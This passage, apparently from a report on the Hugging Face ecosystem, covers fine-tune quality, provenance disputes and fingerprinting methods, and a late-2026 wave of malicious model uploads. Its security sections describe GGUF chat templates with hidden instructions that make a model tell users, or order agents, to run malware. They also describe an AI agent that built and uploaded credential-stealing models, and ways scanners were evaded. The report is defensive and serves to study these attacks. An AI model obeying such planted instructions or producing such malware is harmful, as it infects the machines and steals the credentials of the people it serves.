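| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.5 | 89.0 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 92.1 | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 | 80.7 | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 96.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 |

The large gains are convincing as differences in test score, since luck can't plausibly explain Mistral's rise from 40.6% to 80.7% on 500 questions. The small gains are much weaker evidence, because the researchers picked the best of hundreds of models. The gem in the Qwen2.5-7B family beat the popular model by 0.8 points overall, or about 20 questions out of 2,500, and a gap that size could easily disappear on a new test. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

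Hugging Face had also found GSM8K questions in fine-tuning data, so the maths gains need checking on fresh questions. The most striking gem, the Llama model with 96.0%, was a maths fine-tune by Nvidia rather than by an unknown hobbyist, and its model card reported GSM8K results.

The same data give users who can't test hundreds of models a good reason to choose the popular official version. In the Llama family, the best official version ranked 41st of about 600. It got 71.3% of the questions right, while a model picked at random averaged 60.1%. Even in the Mistral family, where many fine-tunes beat the official versions, a random pick did worse than the best official one.

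Kahana and colleagues also developed a search method that takes less computation. When the method is limited to an average of 50 questions per model, it first gives every model in a family the same 30 questions. It keeps the best 100 models, then gives them more questions in each round and drops the weaker ones. Most models are so much worse than the best that a short test is enough to rule them out. On average, the method chose a model that ranked between first and fourth in its family. A hub could feasibly run something like this regularly, but it would need to retest the finalists on new questions to avoid again favoring models that scored well by luck.

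### What popular models have in common

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) compared the top 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%, ranking them once by monthly downloads and once by likes. All the models had at least two likes. The clearest differences were in documentation. Model cards in the most downloaded group had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 in the bottom group, and included more code examples and links to papers and source code.

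The researchers trained a program to predict a model's popularity from 26 features of its page and files. Given one popular and one unpopular model, the program would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads, and 85% when it was measured by likes. Model card length was the most useful feature for both measures.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that good documentation and popularity go together, but the researchers make no causal claim and did not measure how well the models worked. Large companies have both staff to write documentation and a reputation that attracts downloads, and popular models give their publishers more reason to improve the page. Doubling the length of a model card therefore may not bring in more users. The link still matters because 19 of the 24 hidden gems had no test results on their pages, and only two had results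 relevant to what they were good at.

### What users want and publishers provide

Users say they care about documentation much more than popularity. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., July 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who had released models on Hugging Face and 95 who had used such models in their own software. Among users, 37.5% rated documentation as critical when choosing a model, compared with 26.4% for benchmark results and only 8.3% for likes and similar signals. But the Hub lets people sort models by likes and downloads, so popularity can determine which models they see before they read any documentation.

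Publishers often don't provide what users are looking for. Only 22% said they fully documented more than four fifths of their models, and nearly two thirds said time pressure often or always interfered with documentation. Performance that doesn't match the claims was the most common worry about reusing models among users and tied for first among publishers. 42.1% of users and 32.0% of publishers listed it among their three main worries.

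Ajibode and colleagues also found that publishers and users disagree about where information belongs. Test results appear in the README file for 65.0% of publishers, while 37.7% of users expected them in the model card. Some of this disagreement may be about terminology, since the model card on Hugging Face is the README file. The disagreement about training settings is more practical, because 67.5% of publishers describe them in the README, but 42.0% of users look for them in a separate configuration file, which they can use to repeat the training.

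The survey is small, and only about 6% of those invited took part, so the percentages could easily be inaccurate. The users' accounts of what they do are still informative. When documentation is missing, they say they search other sites, ask the community, run small tests or give up and choose another model. Giving up is reasonable when there are millions of alternatives, but it means that users may never test a strong fine-tune with an empty model card.

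## Disputed origin: testing whether one model was made from another

The family trees on the Hub show only the parent models that publishers declare. A publisher who omits a parent may have skipped a field on a form, or may be passing off someone else's model as original work. Several well-known developers have been publicly accused of building on a model they did not name.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

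On 29 May 2024, three students in California announced Llama3-V, a model that could answer questions about images. Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma were undergraduates at Stanford, and Mustafa Aljadery was at the University of Southern California. Critics soon pointed out that its structure and code were almost identical to those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest (Ramos, 2024, *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project*).

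The most telling evidence was that both models could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of texts more than 2,000 years old, because few developers would think of training an image model to do that. ModelBest confirmed on 2 June that Llama3-V had this ability, according to China Daily (2024).

BestHub reports that Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave identical answers on 87% of 1,000 bamboo-slip images. Llama3-V got 236 wrong and MiniCPM got 194, including 182 that both got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only about 46 images (236 × 194 / 1,000), although some images are hard for any model, which would increase the overlap. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the models giving the same wrong answer, which they did on about 118 images (870 identical answers minus the 752 images both got right).

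The students first replied that their work was older than MiniCPM and that they had reused only its tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. Garg and Sharma then admitted that the architecture was "very similar", apologised and said the original model had been taken down. Sharma said Aljadery had written the code and had not responded when they asked for the training code and proof of originality, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*.

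### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. This type of model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each piece of text. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had made the model by converting and retraining Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) examined the four attention matrices in each layer, which a model uses to relate words to one another. It calculated the standard deviation of each matrix's weights, a measure of how widely they are spread. This gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

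The post also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's analysis was later deleted from GitHub, according to The Decoder, and the dispute faded without an admission or a ruling.

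The copyright notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can reuse code without copying any weights. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it reduces a matrix of millions of weights to a single number. Qwen models had correlations of up to 0.9 with one another, though Alibaba had trained many of them separately. However, Yoon and colleagues showed that known derivatives keep their parent's curves, even after conversion to a mixture of experts. That makes the resemblance suspicious, but unrelated models could still have similar curves.

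### Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model, Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and asked why Cursor hadn't mentioned it at launch. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the finished model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

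Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) openly names the base model as Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on its own tests. The company trained it further on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning to reward good solutions to programming tasks. Cursor kept Kimi K2.5 as the base for its next model, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

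This settled where the model came from, but users had also raised the issue of Kimi's licence. The licence requires a product to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month. Whether Cursor had to do so depended on its revenue and on any separate agreement with Moonshot.

The Llama3-V and Composer 2 disputes ended when the developers admitted what they had done. Huawei admitted nothing, so finding out whether its model was made from another depends on how well anyone can test the models.

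### Comparing the weights

If both sets of weights are available, the simplest check is to subtract one from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. Models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights, even if they learn the same things.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) judged whether two models were suspiciously similar by using the fact that the order of a model's hidden units is arbitrary. Each layer has thousands of these small calculating elements, and swapping two of them, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. A fine-tuned model normally inherits its parent's order, which a separately trained model would be unlikely to share.

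The researchers measured the distance between two models, then shuffled the hidden units in one of them 99 times, measuring again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order is no more likely to give the closest match than any of the shuffled ones. If the original order gives the closest match of all 100, the p-value is 1/100, meaning that independent models would produce this result 1% of the time.

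A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, each unit tends to pair with the unit in the same position. The researchers measured how closely the pairing followed the original order, using the same rank correlation that Su and colleagues used for GPT ratings, and combined the results across all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 possible pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One derivative, a maths model called Llemma, had received an additional 750 billion tokens of training, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

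To check for false alarms, researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting points. Of the 16 p-values they calculated at various stages, only one was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

Llemma is a demanding case, but a test that works on it might not work on a model like Composer 2. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power on its own training of Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model.

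#### Disguised copies

Someone trying to hide a copy can shuffle its hidden units, which defeats the basic test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test around two matrices in each layer that must be shuffled the same way for the model to keep working. The software pairs units in one model with units in the other twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the pairings agree. In related models they agree even after a shuffle.

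This test also works on models with different architectures. The researchers used it to identify which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It still detected a derivative of Llama 2 when they retrained any one of its 32 main processing blocks from scratch. Its p-values are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid, but across 141 pairs of independent models they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. The test would suit the Pangu dispute well because both models are open-weight and have different architectures. A match would also be much stronger evidence than similar standard deviations.

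Other methods that examine a model's internals can miss a real relationship or suggest a false one. *AttnDiff* (2026) found that heavy pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, made some weight-based fingerprints fail. *FNF* (2026) found that CKA, a common measure of similarity between models' internal activity, gave high scores to clearly unrelated models. A high similarity score is therefore little evidence of shared origin without scores from unrelated models for comparison.

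### Comparing the answers

When a company offers a model only through its own product, as Cursor does with Composer 2, outsiders can't compare its weights, but they can still send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave models short random prompts whose next word was hard to guess and recorded how often two models continued with the same token. Any two language models will sometimes agree, so they also measured the suspected derivative's agreement with control models, which should be unrelated to it.

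Suppose a suspect agrees with its supposed parent on 41% of prompts and with 99 unrelated controls on between 18% and 35%. If the supposed parent were unrelated too, it would be just one more model in a group of 100, with a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. The p-value is:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + n) = (1 + 0) / (1 + 99) = 1/100

Here n is the number of controls, and k is the number that agree with the suspect at least as much as the supposed parent does. If two controls had done so, p would be 3/100.

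The number of controls limits how small the p-value can be. HonestAGI compared twelve models, including Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, which leaves only ten as controls. By this method, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/11, or about 9%, even if Qwen resembled Pangu far more closely than any control did.

Nikolić and colleagues use a different calculation, which can give smaller p-values with fewer controls. They compare the supposed parent with each control separately and report a match only if the parent's lead over every control is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts.

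#### Choosing the controls

Both calculations depend on controls that are unrelated to the suspect but otherwise resemble the supposed parent. If the suspect and the supposed parent both write Python code and the controls are general chat models, the suspect may agree with the supposed parent far more often than with the controls simply because both have learned Python. Other Python models would make better controls.

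Controls can also be too closely related to the supposed parent. If some are derived from it, they will agree with the suspect about as often as the parent does, and the test will miss a real derivative.

Nikolić and colleagues tested their method on two collections of models from Hugging Face. The first contained general-purpose models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and the second had smaller, more varied models. The table gives the test's precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) and recall (the share of real derivatives it found).

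| Prompts per model | First collection: precision | First collection: recall | Second collection: precision | Second collection: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

These results used every available base model as a control, 10 in the first collection and 57 in the second. With only four controls, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second.

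With more prompts, the test found more derivatives, but its precision fell slightly. With enough prompts, it detects weak similarities, some of which have causes other than descent. Models trained on much the same web pages, for example, may continue a sentence in the same way even though neither was made from the other. Adding prompts can't remove these false positives, because the models really are similar.

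#### Looking for shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses shared mistakes as evidence, much as ModelBest's supporters did with the bamboo slips. The researchers start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep those that the supposed parent consistently gets wrong, preferring ones on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. They use the 40 best as the parent's fingerprint. They then put each question to the suspected derivative with the answer options in four different orders, and count how many of its 160 replies repeat the parent's mistakes.

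One test of whether a model was made from another was tried on 56 models, including fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would raise a false alarm, the test caught 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). Merges accounted for only 14 of the 98, so the overall rate could hide a poor result on them.

The same experiment showed that the results of answer-based tests can depend heavily on how prompts are formatted. A base model usually receives plain text, while a chat model receives the same text wrapped in a template. When the supposed parent was a base model and most of the suspected derivatives were chat models, Nikolić and colleagues' method ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 46% of the time, no better than chance. When both models received plain text, it did so 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than Stemma.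 Stemma still identified more derivatives at the 1% false-alarm rate.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when someone screens a whole hub. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 models are undeclared derivatives of one base model. At Stemma's published rates, a search would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. More than half of these matches would put an innocent publisher under suspicion, so each match would need a second test, preferably on the weights.

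#### Distillation and shared data

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on answers generated by another (the teacher). The student may pick up the teacher's habits, including its mistakes, without receiving any of its weights. A test based on answers might therefore identify the teacher as the student's parent, while Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent if they started from different random weights. Both results can be correct because a model can inherit behaviour without inheriting weights.

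Zhang and colleagues included distilled models in their benchmark but counted each as a child of the base model whose weights it started from. Their results therefore don't show whether Stemma would identify a distilled model's teacher.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that can distinguish a model's derivatives from models trained separately on the same data. A model tends to memorize text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, so the order of the training data leaves a faint trace that its derivatives inherit. A separate model trained on the same documents in a different random order would not have this trace. In tests on more than 40 fine-tunes, all but six gave p-values of about one in 100 million or less. However, the test requires the parent's training data, which many developers keep secret, and a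 large amount of text from the suspected derivative.

### Filling in missing records

Most gaps in the Hub's records are probably due to carelessness. In June 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were blank. The method of reuse records whether a publisher fine-tuned, merged, quantized or otherwise changed the parent model.

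The researchers trained a program to use each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file to predict the missing entries. These settings often change when a developer makes a derivative. For example, a quantized model may gain quantization settings, and many derivatives lose general text-generation settings.

After the program filled in the gaps, the number of chains with a traceable method of reuse more than quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper's abstract calls this a 75.9% expansion, but that figure is the newly visible chains' share of the new total. The number of traceable licence chains rose from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with an incompatible change rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%, so the missing records had hidden many chains but had not made incompatible changes look much rarer than they were.

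The new entries are predictions, and errors accumulate along a chain. If each entry were right 90% of the time, a three-step chain would be entirely right only 73% of the time. The method also starts from parent links already on the Hub, so it can suggest that a publisher quantized a declared parent, but it can't show that Llama3-V came from MiniCPM.

Hugging Face could look for undeclared parent models by running a weight-based test on new uploads. It already holds the files, and it could start with the few base families that account for a large share of derivatives. A match could lead the publisher to correct the model card before anyone makes a public accusation.

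### What a match proves

A match in the weights is strong evidence that two models are related, but it doesn't show which came first. Zhu and colleagues' test can give the same result if A came from B, if B came from A, or if both came from a third model. Release dates, training logs and copies saved during training can help establish the order. A digital signature on a file can help prove who published it, but not which model they made it from.

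Using someone else's model may also be legal. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, so Huawei could have built on it lawfully as long as it kept the required notices. Proof of copying would have damaged Huawei's claim to have trained its model independently on its own chips. But to prove a breach of the licence, Alibaba would still have needed to show which terms applied and which one Huawei had broken.

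A match between two models' answers is weaker evidence because shared data, distillation or poor controls may explain it. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation and recommend also examining documentation, licences and development records. A failed match doesn't rule out that one model was made from the other, either. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Nikolić and colleagues tested their methods against a developer trying to avoid detection.

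Developers who trained a model from scratch can usually produce better evidence than any fingerprint, because they should have the training code, the logs and some earlier versions of the weights. Sharma and Garg asked Aljadery for the code only after they helped launch Llama3-V.

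## Malicious model files: the November 2026 scan of Hugging Face

Knowing which models a model was derived from doesn't tell a user whether its files are safe to open. On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hugging Face Hub for hidden attacks and found five malicious ones, as described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). All five held models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, and they had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

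### Why opening a model can run code

Weights are only numbers, but a model download usually includes other parts, and some of those are programs.

For years, most developers saved their models with pickle, a part of the Python programming language that can save almost any kind of data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data, which can include calls to functions. Python runs these instructions when it opens the file, so the file's author can run code on the computer of anyone who opens it. Pickle files are closer to programs than to data such as photographs, but people trust them because they think of them as data.

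Safetensors is a newer format designed to prevent this. The file begins with a header that lists the shape and position of each table of weights, and the rest is the weights, so there is nothing to run. The software also refuses to load a file if the listed tables don't fill it exactly, which stops anyone from adding something at the end. PyTorch, the most common software for building models, gives some protection to people who still need pickle files. Since version 2.6, it has by default blocked files that try to run other code.

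A repository can be dangerous even if its weights file is safe. Some models have designs that standard software can't run, so their publishers supply Python files alongside the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. This gives a stranger's code the same access to the computer as the user's own programs, and the code can run before any weights load. Users should leave the option off unless they have read the Python files, and even then it is safer to use an isolated machine.

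The option has also failed to protect people who left it off. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

#### Chat templates

Before a chat model answers, a small program called a chat template joins the whole conversation into one text, with markers to show who wrote what. A GGUF file contains both the template and the model's weights.

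According to Düzgün, llama.cpp and similar programs run the template in a restricted environment, where it cannot reach the rest of the computer. The template can still add text to the conversation that the chat window doesn't display, and the model may follow instructions in that text. Safetensors doesn't prevent this, because models in that format have the same kind of template in a separate file.

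Users trust the template because it looks like formatting, and they trust the answer because they assume the model is responding only to them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends replacing an unknown model's template with a reviewed one, never running a command from a model without understanding the command, and keeping agents that can run commands off machines with real accounts on them.

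The company Pillar Security had already shown in July 2025 that instructions could be hidden in GGUF templates, and Fogel and colleagues later tested the attack on 18 models. Düzgün found people using it on the Hub.

### The five malicious models

An account called Mir2k published two of the models. It created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting, such as "Qwen4-27B". It uploaded "uncensored" models to the other two on 22 and 24 November. Both files had a Windows trojan after the weights. GGUF software reads only the parts of a file that the header points to, so it ignored the trojan and the models worked normally.

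The chat templates were clean at first. On 26 November Mir2k replaced them with versions that contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who ran that command would start the trojan, which could steal passwords saved in the browser, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam. The trojan also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and aimed them at people who work in security. If a message contained a certain common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction that told agents to download and run a script if they had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have done.

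Mir2k's delay shows why a hub needs to recheck a model whenever its files change. A reviewer who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with them. The trojan was already there, but the reviewer would have had to look for it separately.

The evidence doesn't support the figure of more than 2,400 victims in the report's title. Düzgün points out in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading the files did nothing by itself, and anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the command that starts it. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), and there may have been very few.

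Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November, when their downloads had reached 2,807. The next day, KIberblick found one of timdedid's models still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. The file's hash matched the one in Düzgün's report, a match Ollama could have found automatically.

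### A rate of 1.5 per million

Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories in the scan as 226,310, which allows two calculations:

5 / 3,273,389 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1.5 malicious repositories per million

5 / 226,310 × 1,000,000 ≈ 22.1 per million GGUF repositories

The second rate is more useful to someone who runs models with llama.cpp. Someone who picked 100 GGUF repositories at random would have about a 0.2% chance of getting at least one of the five.

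People don't pick models at random, however, and attackers choose names that will attract them. Mir2k's two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads within a week, whereas most models on the Hub never reach 200. All five were advertised to people who wanted a model without refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such tags in July. If the number was similar in November, roughly 1 in 1,300 of these models was malicious, compared with 1 in 650,000 for a model picked at random.

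The rates are also minimums. They describe a single day, so they leave out everything Hugging Face had already removed. Düzgün searched for malicious GGUF models, so the count would not include attacks hidden in Python files, such as two larger campaigns that autumn.

Even a low rate of malicious files can do a lot of harm because one infection may be enough. A server that runs models often holds passwords for a company's databases and cloud accounts, and an attacker who gets those can log in without the malicious model.

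### Counterfeit models

In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. According to Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, the attacker targeted people who run models on GPU servers. If a user enabled `trust_remote_code`, the fakes installed hidden cryptocurrency miners, and some also gave the attacker remote access.

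The fakes were downloaded more than 32,000 times in total. One that contained no model accounted for 28,412 of those downloads. After Pluto complained, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, a copy of the most popular fake was still available from a different account.

The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download, so most downloads probably didn't lead to sustained mining. Pluto watched nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

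A counterfeit can get much more attention if it imitates a new release. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reported a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter among the top trending repositories on the Hub. Its publisher had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a program that stole information from Windows computers. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) reported 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the copy, but HiddenLayer thought the number was almost certainly inflated. If so, the attacker inflated usage numbers as some GPT builders had done in OpenAI's store, but did it to spread malware. The copied card is also a problem because users say they rely on documentation more than anything else when choosing a model.

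Hugging Face verifies some organisations and displays a badge on their pages. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* noted in 2024 that people easily overlook a missing badge, and that a program downloading a model had no way to check whether the publisher was verified.

#### An AI agent that robbed itself

On 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan, the security company JFrog reported a malware campaign on Hugging Face. It believes an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report.

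The agent published a fake fine-tune of Llama that stole passwords and access keys from servers that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the model on its own machine, and the program stole the agent's keys and posted them on Hugging Face. The model contained hidden code in Python files, pickle files and the chat template. Up-to-date software would have blocked the code in the pickle files and chat template, but the code in the Python files still worked on anyone who had turned on `trust_remote_code`.

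About five hours later the same account published another model, this time without weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Most were tests or storage for stolen data, and JFrog found no victims apart from the agent.

The table compares the three campaigns from autumn 2026.

| Campaign | Repositories | What a victim had to do | Known result |
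|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 models (Pluto Security) | 31 | Allow the publisher's code to run | About $5,000 in mined cryptocurrency |
| AI agent's models (JFrog) | 13 | Allow the publisher's code to run, or use software without the newer protections | The agent leaked its own keys |
| Mir2k and timdedid (Düzgün) | 5 | Run a command from the model, or let an agent run one | No confirmed infections |

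The agent's campaign was the least successful, but it may matter most in the future because an agent can change its files after a failed attempt and try again within hours, with little effort from whoever is directing it. ThreatRoundup suggests letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. That would have stopped this theft even if the malicious code had run, because the program sent what it stole to a repository on the Hub.

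### What the Hub's scanners check

Hugging Face scans uploads with several tools, including Picklescan, which checks pickle files against a list of dangerous functions. The company also shows results from Protect AI and JFrog scanners, which look for known malware and dangerous file formats.

Attackers can get past a list of forbidden functions by using one that isn't on it. The security company Checkmarx found such functions, according to ReversingLabs, another security company. ReversingLabs itself found malicious models in damaged pickle files, which Picklescan couldn't scan properly. A list of permitted functions would be safer because it would block any function not on it, although this would also block some harmless models.

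Code in Python files is harder to judge. Antipov says the Protect AI and JFrog scanners missed the fake Qwen2 models because they didn't recognise what the code would do. A program that downloads a file and starts another program may be malware or an ordinary installer.

Scanning also takes time. In March 2026 another fake Qwen2 was on the Hub for three days and was downloaded 108 times. Every scanner had either found no issue or not yet scanned it, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). The file was only 10.2 KB, far smaller than a real language model. A simple rule to hold back any supposed model that small could have caught it.

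Existing scans can miss malicious GGUF files. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and even a 4-bit model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.9 GB. Neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged any of Düzgün's five models. Software can detect extra data at the end of a GGUF file without reading the weights, by comparing the file's actual size with the size calculated from its header. Hugging Face could do this for every upload. Düzgün has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that makes this check and also examines the template. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advises people to read its code before using it.

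Hugging Face may leave a file up even after a scanner flags it. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) found an adapter on the Hub that collected information from the user's computer and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked it as unsafe, but people could still download it. A warning on the web page doesn't protect users whose programs download the file without opening the page.

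#### False alarms

Hugging Face has a good reason not to block everything its scanners flag. As in a search for undeclared parents, most matches would be false, and the imbalance is far greater here because malicious models are so rare. Suppose a scanner catches all five of the malicious GGUF repositories and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 226,305:

226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226 false alarms

Only 5 of the 231 flagged repositories, about 2%, would be malicious. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, there would be 2,263 false alarms, and the malicious share of flagged repositories would fall to 0.2%.

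The Hub was gaining about 2,500 repositories a day in 2026, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 25 false alarms a day from new uploads. A small team could check those by hand while the Hub held the files back. Changes to existing repositories would add more work.

Real scanners flag far more than that. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. The four million may be the number of scans, since *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that the same database held 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. If so, Protect AI flagged nearly 4% of repositories.

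Most of the flagged models are unlikely to be attacks. They include a test model that Hugging Face itself published and YOLO11, a widely used vision model from the company Ultralytics. A warning about a risky file format can be correct even if the publisher meant no harm. But when familiar models have warnings, users learn to ignore warnings, which helps the few publishers who do mean harm.

### How flagged models reach users

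In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues at Adelaide University reported on what happens to models after a scanner flags them. They took 16,977 models from Protect AI's database and searched for their names in public code on GitHub, in the records of fine-tuned models on the Hub, and in Spaces, the small applications that Hugging Face hosts.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Result |
|---|---|
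| Code on GitHub | 3,757 models (22.1%), in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419, made from 136 of the models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 1,239 Spaces, using 657 of the models |

The packages are mostly container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs one may get a flagged model without visiting the model's page or seeing the warning.

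Protect AI flagged distilbert-student, a sentiment-detection model with more than 655,000 downloads, because opening its pickle file could run code. The researchers found the model's name in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Developers had also made 24 fine-tunes from it, and only four of those had switched to safetensors.

A fine-tuned model can inherit a fault in its parent's weights, but it would not normally inherit malicious code hidden in the parent's pickle file, because fine-tuning produces a new weights file. The developer who opens the parent to fine-tune it is in more danger. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 were themselves flagged, but that number may be too low because many of the fine-tunes of distilbert-student had never been scanned.

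The counts measure exposure, not infections. Finding a flagged model's name in a program's code doesn't prove that anyone still runs the program. The flagged model named most often on GitHub was Hugging Face's test model, which developers use mainly in automatic tests. Some repositories also hold a safetensors copy of the weights alongside the flagged file, so a user may never open the flagged one.

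To see how developers load these models, the team analysed 1,156 Python files and extracted the most common patterns. None included a check on who had published the model or a step to make it safe. Some developers passed the name of a flagged model to the loading software and turned on `trust_remote_code` in the same line. Because the method keeps only common patterns, it could have missed a few careful developers. The findings are still strong evidence that most developers leave safety to the software's default settings, so better defaults would protect more people than better warnings. For example, PyTorch's change to how it opens pickle files protects people who have never heard of pickle.

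### What a signature proves

Some researchers have proposed that publishers sign their models. To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and combines the hash with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since.

This would help against counterfeits. Whoever copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could copy the model card but could not forge OpenAI's signature, and software could refuse any file labeled as OpenAI's that lacked that signature. The user's software would need to get OpenAI's public key from a trusted source, because a counterfeiter could create a key and present it as OpenAI's.

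A valid signature doesn't show that a file is safe. Mir2k could have signed both trojans, and the signatures would have been valid. If a signature covers only the weights, an attacker could change the template or any Python files without invalidating it, so it has to cover all three.

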